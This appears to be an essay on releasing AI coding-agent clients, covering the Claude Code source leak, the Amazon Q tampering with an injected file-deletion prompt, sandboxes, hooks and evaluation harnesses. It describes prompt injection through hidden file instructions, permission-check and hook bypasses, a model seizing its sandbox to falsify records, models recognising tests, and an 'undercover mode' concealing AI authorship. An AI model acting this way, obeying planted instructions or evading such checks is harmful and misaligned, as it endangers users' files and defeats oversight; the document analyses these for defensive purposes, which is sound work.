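If a better client speeds up coding by 5% at every AI company, a year's worth of AI progress takes one to four days less. The dispute matters a lot for forecasting what AI agents as a whole will do, but much less for deciding whether to publish a client.

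METR's study of Anthropic is the best test so far of which estimates are more accurate. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the doubled pace. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

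If researchers had to work 40 times as fast to double progress, Anthropic's staff would have to be working at least nearly that fast. Cotra reports that their own informal estimate is about 12 times. She thinks the speed-up must be around 10 times by now, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each new one takes more work. These figures include all the help researchers get from AI, so they don't contradict Kwa's lower estimate for coding alone in the spring.

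This is evidence, though not decisive, against the view that computing power is almost the only limit on progress. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The estimate also relies largely on tasks with clear answers. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, researchers' own speedup need not be nearly as large.

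Anthropic's own account moved in the same direction over the year. In April, according to Kwa, it described its acceleration as "well short" of a doubling. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one indicator in the private version of the same document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

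Computing power is still scarce, though. In August, OpenAI restricted where its Astra model could run, and the computing power used for experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly made up for about 85% of the drop by running experiments on other models, so they evidently had plenty waiting. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink.

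Coding agents can also loosen this limit by making programs run faster on the same chips. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The code a company uses to train its largest models probably has much less waste to remove, but even a modest saving there would free many chips for experiments. A model of progress that treats labour and computing power as separate inputs leaves out this effect.

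For comparison, Kwa says computing power is tripling every year. With Greenblatt's exponents, that growth alone multiplies the combined input to research by about 1.6 a year.

### What AI agents can do for safety research

AI agents have already done some safety research very well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to fix ten faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fault, the agents devised training methods and data, aiming to improve several safety scores at once without making the model much less capable overall.

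The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults and beat ideas from experienced researchers. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used for development, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results. If these findings hold more widely, one researcher could work on many such faults at once.

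An earlier experiment at Anthropic gave agents a more open-ended problem, how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score started from the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, and measured how much of it a method closed. Two researchers closed 23% in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents' total is about ten times the hours two people work in a week, so the comparison somewhat favors the agents. Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and the scoring method, and that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size it uses in its products.

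Agents in both experiments had a score to improve, but safety researchers often don't. They have to decide which dangers deserve attention and whether a proposed experiment would reveal anything about them.

Researchers have begun to test this kind of judgement. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research. *rTaste* (2026), which cites it, evaluates the early-stage judgement of research agents. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still falls well short of them at choosing goals.

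Models do better at choosing the next step in a project already under way. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to what the researcher did in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64%. But Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had done badly, so the results don't show that the models have better judgement than researchers overall.

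*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with the papers that researchers in the same fields published the following year. The models chose many of the same problems and methods, but rarely arrived at the specific approaches the researchers pursued. The models' poor judgement therefore slows capabilities research as well.

Bad proposals from coding agents probably do more damage in safety research than in capabilities research. A bad method for improving a model's mathematics leaves the test score low, so the researcher drops it. But a bad method for making a model honest may raise the score by teaching the model to recognise the test. Chen and colleagues guarded against this with a separate benchmark and longer conversations, but such checks work best for faults that researchers already know how to provoke.

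Coding tools help most with safety work that has a clear result to check. They can build test environments, run a model through thousands of scenarios, write the software for interpretability experiments and train away a fault that a benchmark measures well. They can also reproduce published results. On CORE-Bench, which tests this using a paper's code and data, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. Coding tools help much less with choosing which failures to study, designing a test for a danger nobody has seen yet, or deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

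### Safety research may need fewer chips

If capabilities research involves more coding than safety research, coding tools may speed it up more. But if it also spends more time waiting for chips, it gains less from faster coding.

In the earlier example, programming fills 60% of the working time in a capabilities project and 30% in an alignment project. If a tool doubles the speed of programming, capabilities researchers work 1.43 times as fast and alignment researchers 1.18 times. But labour might have a higher exponent in alignment research, because alignment experiments are cheaper. If the exponent is 0.4 for capabilities and 0.8 for alignment, progress speeds up by 15% in capabilities and 14% in alignment, so capabilities research loses almost all of its advantage.

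The exponents 0.4 and 0.8 are assumptions, and a small change to either would put one field or the other ahead. The $18,000 experiment and the small models that Chen and colleagues used suggest that some useful safety research needs few chips. But the supervision method didn't carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models, so safety researchers may need expensive experiments to check whether results from cheap ones still hold. OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will help with alignment, but warns that safety work may not keep pace and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor.

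## What outsiders did with published, leaked and reverse-engineered clients

How much a release changes depends on what outsiders could have learned and done without it. Coding clients offer useful evidence because people have studied them by reverse-engineering the finished program, through an accidental leak, and from source that the maker published. If reverse engineers can recover nearly everything that matters, publication adds little for safety or capabilities.

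### What one developer recovered from Copilot

The Copilot extension ships as minified JavaScript, which still runs but is hard to read because its comments have been removed and its names shortened. Before 2023, a developer curious how Copilot produced such good suggestions wrote tools to split the file into modules and tidy them up, then named and annotated the most interesting ones by hand.

For a competitor, the best find was how the extension built its prompt. Copilot often suggested functions from elsewhere in the user's project, which the model couldn't have learned in training. It knew about them because the extension was sending them. The extension took other files in the same programming language, cut them into overlapping windows of 60 lines and compared each window with the file the user was editing. It used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words that two texts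 share by the number of distinct words in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two texts that share 30 of their 100 distinct words score 0.3. The extension put the highest-scoring window from each file into the prompt as a comment, ahead of the user's own code. It also contained a small statistical model that estimated whether a suggestion was worth requesting, based on 11 inputs, including the programming language and the last character before the cursor. If the model's score was below 15%, the extension didn't send the request.

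The same analysis also covered privacy. After the user accepted a suggestion, the extension checked five times, between 15 seconds and 10 minutes later, whether the suggestion was still in the code. It also captured the surrounding code 30 seconds after the user accepted or rejected a suggestion. If the user had opted out of sharing code, those snippets never left the machine. The developer confirmed this by reading the extension's code and logging the data just before the extension sent it.

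So a determined outsider could get both the tricks and the privacy check without Microsoft's help. GitHub also discussed the main trick publicly in a June 2023 post, which quoted one of its engineers saying that pulling similar text from neighbouring editor tabs had been "a huge lift in our acceptance rate" (GitHub, 2023). The Microsoft developer asked about open-sourcing the extension that same month. A rival would have learned little from the source code that wasn't already public.

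The reverse engineering had limits that mattered more for safety work. It covered version 1.57, with the privacy check repeated on version 1.65. Some of the manual work would have to be redone for later versions. The reverse engineering also didn't give anyone permission to publish an improved extension.

### How readable Claude Code already was

Claude Code was also fairly open to inspection before its source leaked. *cchistory* (Zechner, 2025) describes a tool that collects the system prompts and tool definitions from successive versions and shows what changed. Zechner, a heavy user of Claude Code, had noticed that prompt changes could make Claude use its tools more or less efficiently.

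*How Claude Code actually works* describes a method for extracting about 3,000 modules from each release of the compiled program and searching them for hidden features and server addresses. It also describes capturing the client's network traffic when reading the code isn't enough.

Some people reverse-engineer a client to use its maker's models from other software. *Copilot API* presents a tool that lets other clients, including Claude Code, use the models behind GitHub Copilot. Barbaste and colleagues found that Pi can identify itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code, so that subscribers can use their plan through Pi. They call this "harness mimicry". Keeping a client closed evidently does not ensure that people use the model only through it.

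When the Claude Code source leaked, one commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* dismissed its importance, saying, "Anyone who really wanted that already had it." This is nearly right about the prompts, which were already in the program as plain text. It is less convincing about the rest of the code, because the minified version lacked the original names, the division into files and the comments in which Anthropic's engineers explained their decisions.

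### The leak of 31 March 2026

Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm, a public software registry, with a source map in the package. A source map links minified code back to the original so that developers can trace errors. This one pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that anyone could download. The archive held about 512,000 lines of TypeScript in some 1,900 files. The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the source map and posted about it on X, and within hours people had copied the code to GitHub.

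According to InfoQ, the software Anthropic used to build Claude Code generates source maps by default, and an ordinary check of the package's contents would have caught the file. Anthropic called the leak a packaging issue caused by human error. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, quotes a security researcher who thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this. A similar leak had happened in February 2025 with an early version of the tool.

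The archive contained the permission logic for roughly 40 tools, a 46,000-line component that handles requests to the model, and dozens of switches for features that Anthropic had not released, but no model weights, customer data or credentials. One of the unreleased features, Kairos, would keep an agent running in the background. *Inside Claude Code* describes how it would merge duplicate memories and remove contradictions.

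Anthropic responded with takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that copyright owners use to have copies removed from websites. GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that one of them was a copy of Anthropic's public repository, owned by a developer known as Theo, that contained none of the leaked code. Anthropic then withdrew most of the notices and, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, limited them to one repository and 96 copies of it.

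By then, Sigrid Jin, a student at the University of British Columbia, and Yeachan Heo had used AI agents to recreate Claude Code's architecture in a few hours. Their project, Claw Code, received about 100,000 stars on GitHub within days. It has Python and Rust versions, and its creators say it contains none of Anthropic's files. They call it a clean-room version, a term that normally means the programmers worked from a description and never saw the original.

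It is unclear whether Anthropic could have stopped it. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* notes that Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, and that US courts have refused copyright to works made entirely by AI. A court might therefore find that Anthropic has weaker rights over its client than the takedown notices implied. A company that keeps its client closed may be relying mostly on secrecy, which it loses with the first leak.

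### Safety uses of the leaked source

The clearest safety benefit came within days of the Claude Code leak. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) reports that the security firm Adversa AI had found that, under some conditions, the client didn't enforce users' rules about which commands the agent must never run. In Adversa's tests, the model refused some obviously malicious commands, but the firm warned that a better-disguised attack might get past the model too.

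Readable source probably helped Adversa find the faulty check. Adversa quoted an Anthropic engineer's comment explaining the assumption behind the check, and minifying removes such comments. The check was also in the minified program, so a patient reverse engineer could have found it earlier. The leak may instead have helped mainly by drawing attention to Claude Code.

Anthropic reportedly fixed the flaw soon afterwards, and a corrected version of the check reportedly already existed inside the company. If so, outsiders did not supply the fix, and at most the leak got it to customers sooner. That could still be a real benefit, because an unreleased fix doesn't protect users, and the earlier research on software vendors found that public disclosure tends to speed up patches.

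Attackers could read the same code. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium told SecurityWeek that it showed how the tool enforces permissions and resists abuse, though it was not a foolproof guide to exploitation. She also expected criminals to build lookalikes that install malware. A planned release would also expose the tool's defenses, but the risk from lookalikes might be smaller because users could compare a suspicious copy with an official repository.

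Other people used the code to check how Claude Code treats third parties. Amplifying searched it for the names of other companies and found seven places where particular vendors got special handling, such as cleaner display of their tools' output. Readers also found an "undercover mode" for work on public open-source projects, which instructs the model not to reveal internal codenames or mention that it is an AI. This matters to the volunteers who maintain such projects, since some of them would review an AI's contribution differently.

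A leak only shows one version, though. Two days later, Anthropic released version 2.1.91, which secretly checked whether certain users appeared to be in China or connected to a Chinese AI lab. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that the client passed on the result through barely visible changes to the system prompt. According to Malwarebytes, a developer called Thereallo found the function by reverse-engineering the minified client, where a line giving the date also served as the marker. Anthropic withdrew the feature after an outcry.

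As with Grok Build and ZCode, outsiders found the problem without published source code. But the marker seems to have gone unnoticed in public for about three months, even though the program is one of the most closely watched of its kind. If the complete repository had been open, anyone comparing two versions could have seen the marker on the first day.

Nearly all these uses concern product security, privacy or transparency, and only the findings about permissions come close to catastrophic-risk safety.

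### What researchers could study only with source

Source code can also help researchers explain an agent's behaviour. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) gives the example of earlier studies that found successful coding agents take fewer steps than failing ones. The steps alone don't show whether the client searches efficiently, stops bad attempts early or just has a low step limit. Some of those studies also used different models for different agents, which made the client's contribution even harder to isolate.

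The same problem arises in safety research. If an agent almost never deletes files outside its project folder, the model may rarely attempt it, or the client may be blocking the attempts. If the client is blocking them, the model might delete such files when run in another client. The client's permission code helps researchers tell which explanation is right.

Rombaut chose 13 open-source agents from 22 candidates and compared them in 12 respects, tying each finding to a file and line number. The agents gave their models between zero and 37 tools, and together they used seven strategies for shortening long conversations. Eleven of the 13 combined several kinds of control loop, for example by letting the model act freely and then having it try again if the tests failed.

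The study included only agents with published source code. This excluded Claude Code, which Anthropic distributed as a compiled program, and also Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub's Copilot Workspace. The study's account of how coding agents work therefore leaves out several of the best-known products.

Barbaste and colleagues filled part of this gap with the leaked copy of Claude Code. They also examined permissions and approvals in much more depth than Rombaut, who covered only the isolation of commands. Without the leak, a comparison of safeguards across the main products would have had a large gap.

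Barbaste and colleagues call their Claude Code analysis the weakest part of the study for reproducibility. Anyone can download the exact version of Codex they read, but checking their claims about Claude Code requires finding a leaked copy that Anthropic has tried to remove. That copy, version 2.1.88, also became outdated quickly, and by July users were running 2.1.206.

This mattered most when the researchers studied changes over time. They compared saved April versions of eight systems with the July versions, but had no newer source for Claude Code. In the open clients, they could see how safeguards changed. Mistral Vibe deleted a "Never Commit" rule from its prompt. Codex's newest prompts also dropped a rule against commits (recording changes in the project's history), relying on configurable settings instead. A safety researcher would want to know about such changes, because a setting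 that the client enforces may be more reliable than an instruction that the model can ignore, but it may also be off by default.

### Copying between products

People who wanted to build better agents also studied the leaked code. *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing* is a chapter of an online book that explains how Claude Code works, with references to individual lines. The chapter describes, among other things, how Anthropic marks code that needs attention whenever it launches a new model. Claw Code gave developers a working imitation of Claude Code to experiment with.

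The bigger worry is that established competitors would copy what they read. Barbaste and colleagues traced a good deal of copying between April and July 2026, just after the leak. The right-hand column of the table gives a judgement of whether a competitor needed leaked code to copy each feature, based on how the feature works.

| Feature | Original | Copied or supported by | Did copying require leaked code? |
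| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names of the events that trigger hooks | Claude Code | Codex | No, users write these names in their own settings |
| Format of saved sessions and settings | Claude Code | Codex, which can import them | No, the files are on the user's disk |
| Folder for skills (packaged instructions for the agent) | Claude Code | OpenCode, which also reads it | No, the folder is on the user's disk |
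| Format for plugins | Claude Code | OpenHands | No, plugin authors need to know it |
| Form of the tool that starts another agent | Claude Code | OpenHands | No, the client sends tool definitions to the model |
| Division of the prompt into fixed and changing parts, which saves money | Claude Code | OpenHands | Probably not, because captured requests would show it |
| Method for matching edits to a file | OpenCode | Hermes | No, the source is public |
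| Automatic review of approvals | Codex | Hermes | No, the source is public |
| Instructions for coordinating agents | OpenClaw | Hermes | No, the source is public |
| Hints about the project's context | Goose | Hermes | No, the source is public |

Competitors mostly copied Claude Code's surface features, such as names, formats and folders, partly to make switching easy for its users. That motive is commercial, and copying these features does little for an agent's ability. Hermes copied four internal mechanisms, all from open-source projects, and its developers credited the sources in comments.

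Published code spreads quickly into other products, and some of it adds safeguards, such as Codex's automatic review of approvals. Hermes now has this safeguard partly because its developers could read how Codex did it. Codex had added the reviewer during the same three months, after Claude Code had a similar one. Barbaste and colleagues do not say whether OpenAI's engineers took the idea from Claude Code, from the leaked source or from neither.

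Other features spread in the same period, though it is unclear whether clients copied them from one another. Three systems now load tools only when needed, up from one. All four of the model makers' own clients now have a planning mode in which the agent can read but not change anything, up from two. Some of these features were probably invented independently. The researchers say Codex's version of tool loading was.

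Licences allow more complete copying. Alibaba built Qwen Code by modifying Google's Gemini CLI, so it didn't have to write a client for its open-weight models from scratch. This is the most direct capability benefit in the record, and it came from an official release. It is hard to say how much this sped Alibaba up, because a basic harness takes very little code and Alibaba could have started from another open client.

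### Did rivals' agents improve because of the leak?

Commentators expected competitors to benefit from the leaked code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) called the leak a free engineering education for every competitor, and heise online called it a gold mine. Nolan wrote more cautiously that a competitor could use the code to improve its own product.

None of them offered a measurement, and there is no sign in the record that the leak made any rival's agent more capable. Barbaste and colleagues read source code and ran no benchmarks, so their evidence of copying can't show that performance improved. The measured differences between harnesses are small, which also makes a large gain unlikely.

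xAI is the most obvious place to look. It launched Grok Build in May 2026, less than two months after the leak, and heise online mentions xAI as a grateful recipient of Claw Code without explaining what xAI did with it. Grok Build's documentation describes context files, hooks and skills much like those of other clients, but these were public conventions by then. Since xAI has published the source, someone could now compare it with the leaked code.

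A better test would run several rival clients' releases from before and after 31 March on the same tasks with one fixed model. Ben Sghaier and colleagues have already used this method on successive versions of Qwen Code. A general rise in scores after March would be weak evidence, since developers improve their clients anyway. The evidence would be stronger if only the clients that adopted Claude Code's undocumented internals improved.

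The most valuable thing competitors learned from the leak may have been Claude Code's roadmap. Axios noted that outsiders had reverse-engineered the client before, and that the new information was the planned features for longer autonomous work, deeper memory and cooperation between agents. A company that publishes its client on purpose can leave out unreleased features, so the leak told competitors more about its plans than a normal release would.

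In other respects the leak gave competitors less. A leak comes with no licence, and a company's lawyers might tell its engineers not to look at the code. Competitors could therefore have made more use of an official release, so the lack of performance gains after the leak is weaker evidence about the effects of an official release than it first appears.

For similar reasons, the safety benefits of open-sourcing are probably larger than the leak suggests. Anthropic invited no contributions, so an engineer who saw how to strengthen a permission check had no official way to submit the change and no right to distribute a corrected client. But the code attracted enormous attention because it had been secret. An ordinary release might get far fewer readers in its first week, and perhaps none from security firms seeking publicity.

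### Guards and tests from outsiders

Outsiders can build on a published client as well as read it. After Microsoft released Copilot Chat, *microsoft/vscode-copilot-chat* (Willison, 2025) went through its prompts and found a large set of tests. The tests save the model's answers in a database and replay them, so the same test gives the same result every time.

A safety researcher could use this to check whether the client responds correctly when a model requests a forbidden command. The researcher would save one dangerous request and replay it against every new version of the client. If a version let the request through, the cause would be a change made since the previous version. Measuring how often a new model makes such requests would still require live runs.

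The most direct measure of outside contributions to safety would be the number of changes to permission and sandbox code that Codex, Copilot Chat and Gemini CLI accepted from people outside the companies. Their public histories make such a count possible, but it would have to exclude changes by employees and changes that only reorganize code or make permission prompts less annoying.

Outsiders have also built guards around clients instead of inside them. In June 2026 the software company Databricks released Omnigent, an open-source program that runs other companies' coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Barbaste and colleagues explain how it applies one set of rules to all of them. Where a client offers hooks, Omnigent uses them to inspect an action before it happens, and blocks the action if the check itself fails. It can also keep real credentials out of the sandbox by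 giving the agent a placeholder, which a separate program swaps for the real one as the request leaves the machine.

To do this for Claude Code, Omnigent needed a documented place to attach the check, but not Anthropic's source code. Its protection is uneven, since Claude Code runs inside Omnigent's own sandbox while Codex relies on OpenAI's. An external guard also can't easily correct a mistake in the client's permission logic, such as the one Adversa found.

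Outsiders also don't need source code to report flaws. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) responds to a researcher whose series of posts, "The Month of AI Bugs", covered how someone could misuse two of Amazon's coding tools by hiding instructions in a file. The Amazon Q extension has an open repository, while Barbaste and colleagues list Kiro's command-line client as closed. The researcher's work led to a security bulletin that covered both products.

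An open-source licence clearly helps after the original developers lose interest. Aider, one of the oldest coding agents, had its last stable release in February 2026 and now receives little more than maintenance. Community members continue its development in a fork they run. Users of an abandoned closed client would have no such fork, and its safeguards would stay the same while the models behind it became more capable.

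### The tampering with Amazon Q

Accepting contributions from strangers also carries a risk. In July 2025 someone inserted a prompt into the Amazon Q Developer extension for VS Code that instructed the agent to delete the user's files. CyberInsider reports that the attack appears to have begun on 13 July, based on a timeline that security researcher Michael Bargury reconstructed from GitHub's public logs.

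AWS, Amazon's cloud company, confirmed in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that the code went out to users in version 1.84.0. A syntax error kept the code from running, and AWS found no changes to customers' systems. The company revoked the stolen credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

The attacker got in through an access token, a credential that lets a program act on a repository. AWS had given this token more permissions than it needed. AWS (2025) explained in a second bulletin how an outsider could obtain such a token. Anyone can propose a change to a public repository by opening a pull request. If the owner's system automatically builds the proposed version to test it, it runs the stranger's code, which could extract the token. AWS said an attacker had used this technique against the repository for its VS Code tools.

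The company's own account makes the open contribution process the attacker's likely way in. But Bargury told The Stack that the "key evidence" was still missing, because nobody outside the company had seen the pull requests that extracted the token.

The attacker needed a system that ran strangers' code automatically and a token with permission to change the repository, so the public code does not seem to have been the weak point. AWS now advises customers to avoid building untrusted contributors' pull requests automatically, or to build them on separate machines. A maker could also publish its source without accepting outside changes, as xAI does with Grok Build, but it would then lose the safeguards that supporters of release hope outsiders will contribute.

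Public access did not prevent the attack either. The malicious code entered an open repository and reached users even though the attacker, who claimed to be exposing "AI security theater", had made it fairly conspicuous. According to The Information, AWS issued no public advisory until after the news site 404 Media had reported the incident. If the payload had worked, customers could have lost files in the meantime. The public logs were more useful afterwards, when Bargury could use them to establish what had happened without waiting for AWS to explain it.

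Closed clients are exposed to similar attacks through the open-source packages inside them. Claude Code, for example, depends on axios, a package for sending web requests. On the day Claude Code's source leaked, attackers published malicious versions of the package. InfoQ warned that anyone who installed or updated Claude Code during a period of about three hours that night might have received a malicious version of axios.

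## Releasing guards, tests or interfaces without the whole client

The leak of Claude Code's source exposed both the permission checks that interested security researchers and the unreleased features that interested competitors. A company planning a release can separate the two. It can publish one guard or its tests, let outsiders attach their own code to a closed client, or show the source to a few researchers under an agreement. If these steps give safety researchers most of what they need, the safety case for publishing the rest is weaker.

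### Publishing a sandbox by itself

Anthropic keeps Claude Code closed but has published its sandbox. The catalogue entry *Sandbox Runtime* dates the release to 20 October 2025, and ecosyste.ms' *@anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime* lists the licence as Apache 2.0.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains how the sandbox works. If the model runs a script that installs a package, the operating system lets the script, and any program it starts, change files only inside the project folder. The script can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests to approved domains and asks the user about new ones. Each restriction depends on the other. Without the network restriction, a hijacked agent could send the user's login keys to an attacker. Without the file restriction, it could tamper with files to escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

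Anthropic said it released the code to help other teams build safer agents, and Microsoft has adopted it. Microsoft's package is a fork of Anthropic's, adapted for VS Code, according to the readme reproduced in Pkg Stats' *@vscode/sandbox-runtime*. Desktop Insights, which tracks about 29,000 desktop apps, lists nine that contain the fork. Eight of these are versions of VS Code, VSCodium or Positron, which share VS Code's codebase, so they mostly reflect one decision by Microsoft. Mill, in *sandbox-runtime*, also mentions an extension that adds Anthropic's sandbox to Pi, which has none of its own. The original package had about 340,000 downloads in one month of spring 2026, but some of these may have come from Claude Code users.

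Outsiders have already improved Anthropic's sandbox. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug that stopped the sandbox from enforcing its network restrictions when a user's policy listed no allowed domains. People who meant to block all of the agent's network access may therefore have had no network protection. A GitHub user reported the bug and Anthropic fixed it. Finding it may not have required the source, since anyone who tried to reach a website from inside the sandbox could have noticed it. Being able to run the sandbox separately from Claude Code may have helped outsiders as much as having the source.

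A sandbox also helps people building stronger AI, because it lets agents work with less supervision. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. An engineer tempted to delete the approval prompts could use the sandbox instead and get much of the same speed with a guard still in place. But Anthropic's package relies on isolation tools that already exist for Linux and macOS, so an AI company could build something similar without it.

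The published sandbox is only part of Claude Code's protection. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox is off by default, and the client's file tools and hooks run outside it. zhanghandong's analysis of the leaked source shows that a separate layer translates Claude Code's settings and permission rules into instructions for the sandbox. Anthropic has not published that layer, and if it passes on the wrong list of folders, the sandbox will enforce that list.

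Microsoft released its own sandbox, MXC, under the MIT licence in June 2026. GitHub (2026) built Copilot's local sandbox on it, but so far this isolates only shell commands. Because the source is public, Holmwood (2026) could describe MXC in *MXC Internals* without reverse-engineering it. One file contains an emergency filter that stops an agent from getting access to an entire drive or the Windows folder. A comment in the file lists ways around the filter, including links and old-style short folder names. This list is useful to attackers as well as to defenders trying to fix the filter.

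A guard with public source may still rely on closed code. One of MXC's isolation methods depends on a Windows component that Microsoft had not released, so Holmwood couldn't determine what privileges the agent would have. MXC's readme also warns users not to treat any of its configurations as a security boundary yet.

### Publishing tests

Microsoft opened its prompt-testing infrastructure, as promised. It published the tests with the Copilot Chat client, so this is not an example of tests released alone, but it does show what outsiders can do with them.

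Microsoft's *Contributing to GitHub Copilot Chat* describes simulation tests that send prompts to real models. Each test runs ten times because the answers vary, and a baseline file records the results. Outsiders can write and run tests, but only VS Code team members may add to the official collection of stored answers that the tests replay, so a team member has to delete and regenerate any that an outsider submits. This rule makes it harder to slip in fabricated answers, but a new safety test that needs stored answers can't join the official suite until someone at Microsoft runs it.

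Ten runs are enough to find common failures but not rare ones. Suppose an agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a file 5% of the time. The chance that it never does so in ten runs is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If it obeys 1% of the time, a researcher needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. A researcher who has the test code can do more runs, but has to pay for them.

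A test suite that measures how well an agent works also helps people improve the agent. A better suite could have caught Qwen Code's sudden jump in token use, for example. Developers can also use test scores to guide automatic changes to a harness, as in the Meta-Harness experiment. A general test suite may therefore advance capabilities more than a sandbox does.

A company could publish only its tests of dangerous behaviour, which would help someone building a stronger agent much less than the whole client would. The tests would be most useful if they ran against the finished program. For example, a test with a planted instruction only needs to start the client and check whether a forbidden file has changed, so researchers could also run it on competitors' closed clients. But models may learn to recognise published tests that end up in their training data, so the company would need to keep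 some private.

### Hooks

A hook is a program that the user supplies and the client runs at a particular moment. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists 33 such moments for Claude Code, from the start of a session to its end. The most useful one for safety is just before a tool call, when the hook receives the call's details and can block it.

This short script stops the agent from sending changes to a shared server:

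```bash
#!/bin/bash
command=$(jq -r '.tool_input.command')
if [[ "$command" == *"git push"* ]]; then
  echo "A person has to do this." >&2
  exit 2
fi
```

The script uses a small program called `jq` to extract the command the model has proposed. If the command contains `git push`, the script prints a reason and exits with code 2. Claude Code then blocks the command and shows the model the reason. Otherwise the script does nothing, and the client's normal permission rules apply.

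A guard like this is easy to get wrong. The command `git -C project push` also sends changes to the server, but it doesn't contain the phrase `git push`, so the script lets it through. If `jq` isn't installed, the script has no text to search and never blocks anything. According to a 2025 version of Anthropic's documentation, a hook that failed with an error code other than 2 also let the action go ahead. Newer versions of the software have a setting that blocks the action instead, according to the third-party guide claude.nagdy.me. That setting wouldn't help with a missing `jq`, because this script would still finish without reporting an error.

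A hook can also call a second model, so researchers could have that model judge every action Claude Code proposes and measure how many dangerous ones it catches. A company's administrators can impose hooks that employees can't switch off in their own settings. The February 2026 release of Microsoft's VS Code added hooks that can block commands (GitHub, 2026).

Hooks can also make an agent more capable. One type runs when the model is about to stop and can make it continue. A developer could use it to keep the agent running until all the tests pass, which would be useful for long unattended jobs.

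A researcher who uses hooks on a closed client has to trust that they run whenever the maker says they do. Anthropic documents one tool, for ending a conversation, that skips the hooks before and after a tool call. That exception seems harmless, but without the source code it is hard to be sure there are no others.

### Running closed clients under test

Hooks let outsiders add a guard, but evaluators also need to run an agent many times and record what it does. Many use Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* describes an add-on that runs commercial coding agents, including Claude Code, inside Inspect. The add-on first appeared in September 2025 and, according to Meridian Labs' list of changes, added support for Codex CLI within a week and Gemini CLI the following February.

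The evaluator installs the ordinary client in a sandbox and redirects its requests. UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* explains the steps:

1. The client sends its prompt to a proxy inside the sandbox, as if the proxy were the model maker's server.
2. The proxy passes the prompt to Inspect, which records it and sends it to whichever model the evaluator has chosen.
3. Inspect records the model's answer and returns it to the client.
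4. The client carries out any tool calls in the sandbox and sends the results back with its next prompt.

None of this requires the client's source. It works with Claude Code because users can change the address the client sends its requests to, an option Anthropic could remove.

Evaluators can also review each tool call before it reaches the client. If they reject a call, Inspect sends the model the reason and prompts it to try again, and the client receives only the new answer. A researcher could therefore test the same approval rule on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI without modifying any of them. Meridian Labs' *Agent Scaffolds* describes another tool that uses a model as an auditor to test these clients.

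Inspect records what the model requests, but not what the client does inside the sandbox. It gets the results from the client's next prompt, which could report them incorrectly. A capable model might also gain full control of the sandbox and interfere with the messages. UK AISI therefore recommends using one of Inspect's own agents when a reliable record of tool calls matters. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because the researcher is no longer testing the product people use.

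The default settings also change the product in ways that matter for safety. Inspect SWE turns off the client's permission prompts and sandbox, so a test with these settings can't measure how well those protections work. The bridge ignores the client's choice of reasoning effort, and it sends Claude Code's background requests to the model under test instead of the smaller model that normally handles them. Since March 2026, Inspect SWE has retried refusals in Claude Code up to three times by default. To measure how often the agent refuses, a researcher has to turn this off or count the retries.

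People building stronger models can use the same approach. EvalScope's *External Agent Bridge Mode* describes a similar tool that can run Claude Code with competing models and save a full record of each session. Developers could use these records to see where their model performs poorly in a rival's client.

### Source access for vetted researchers

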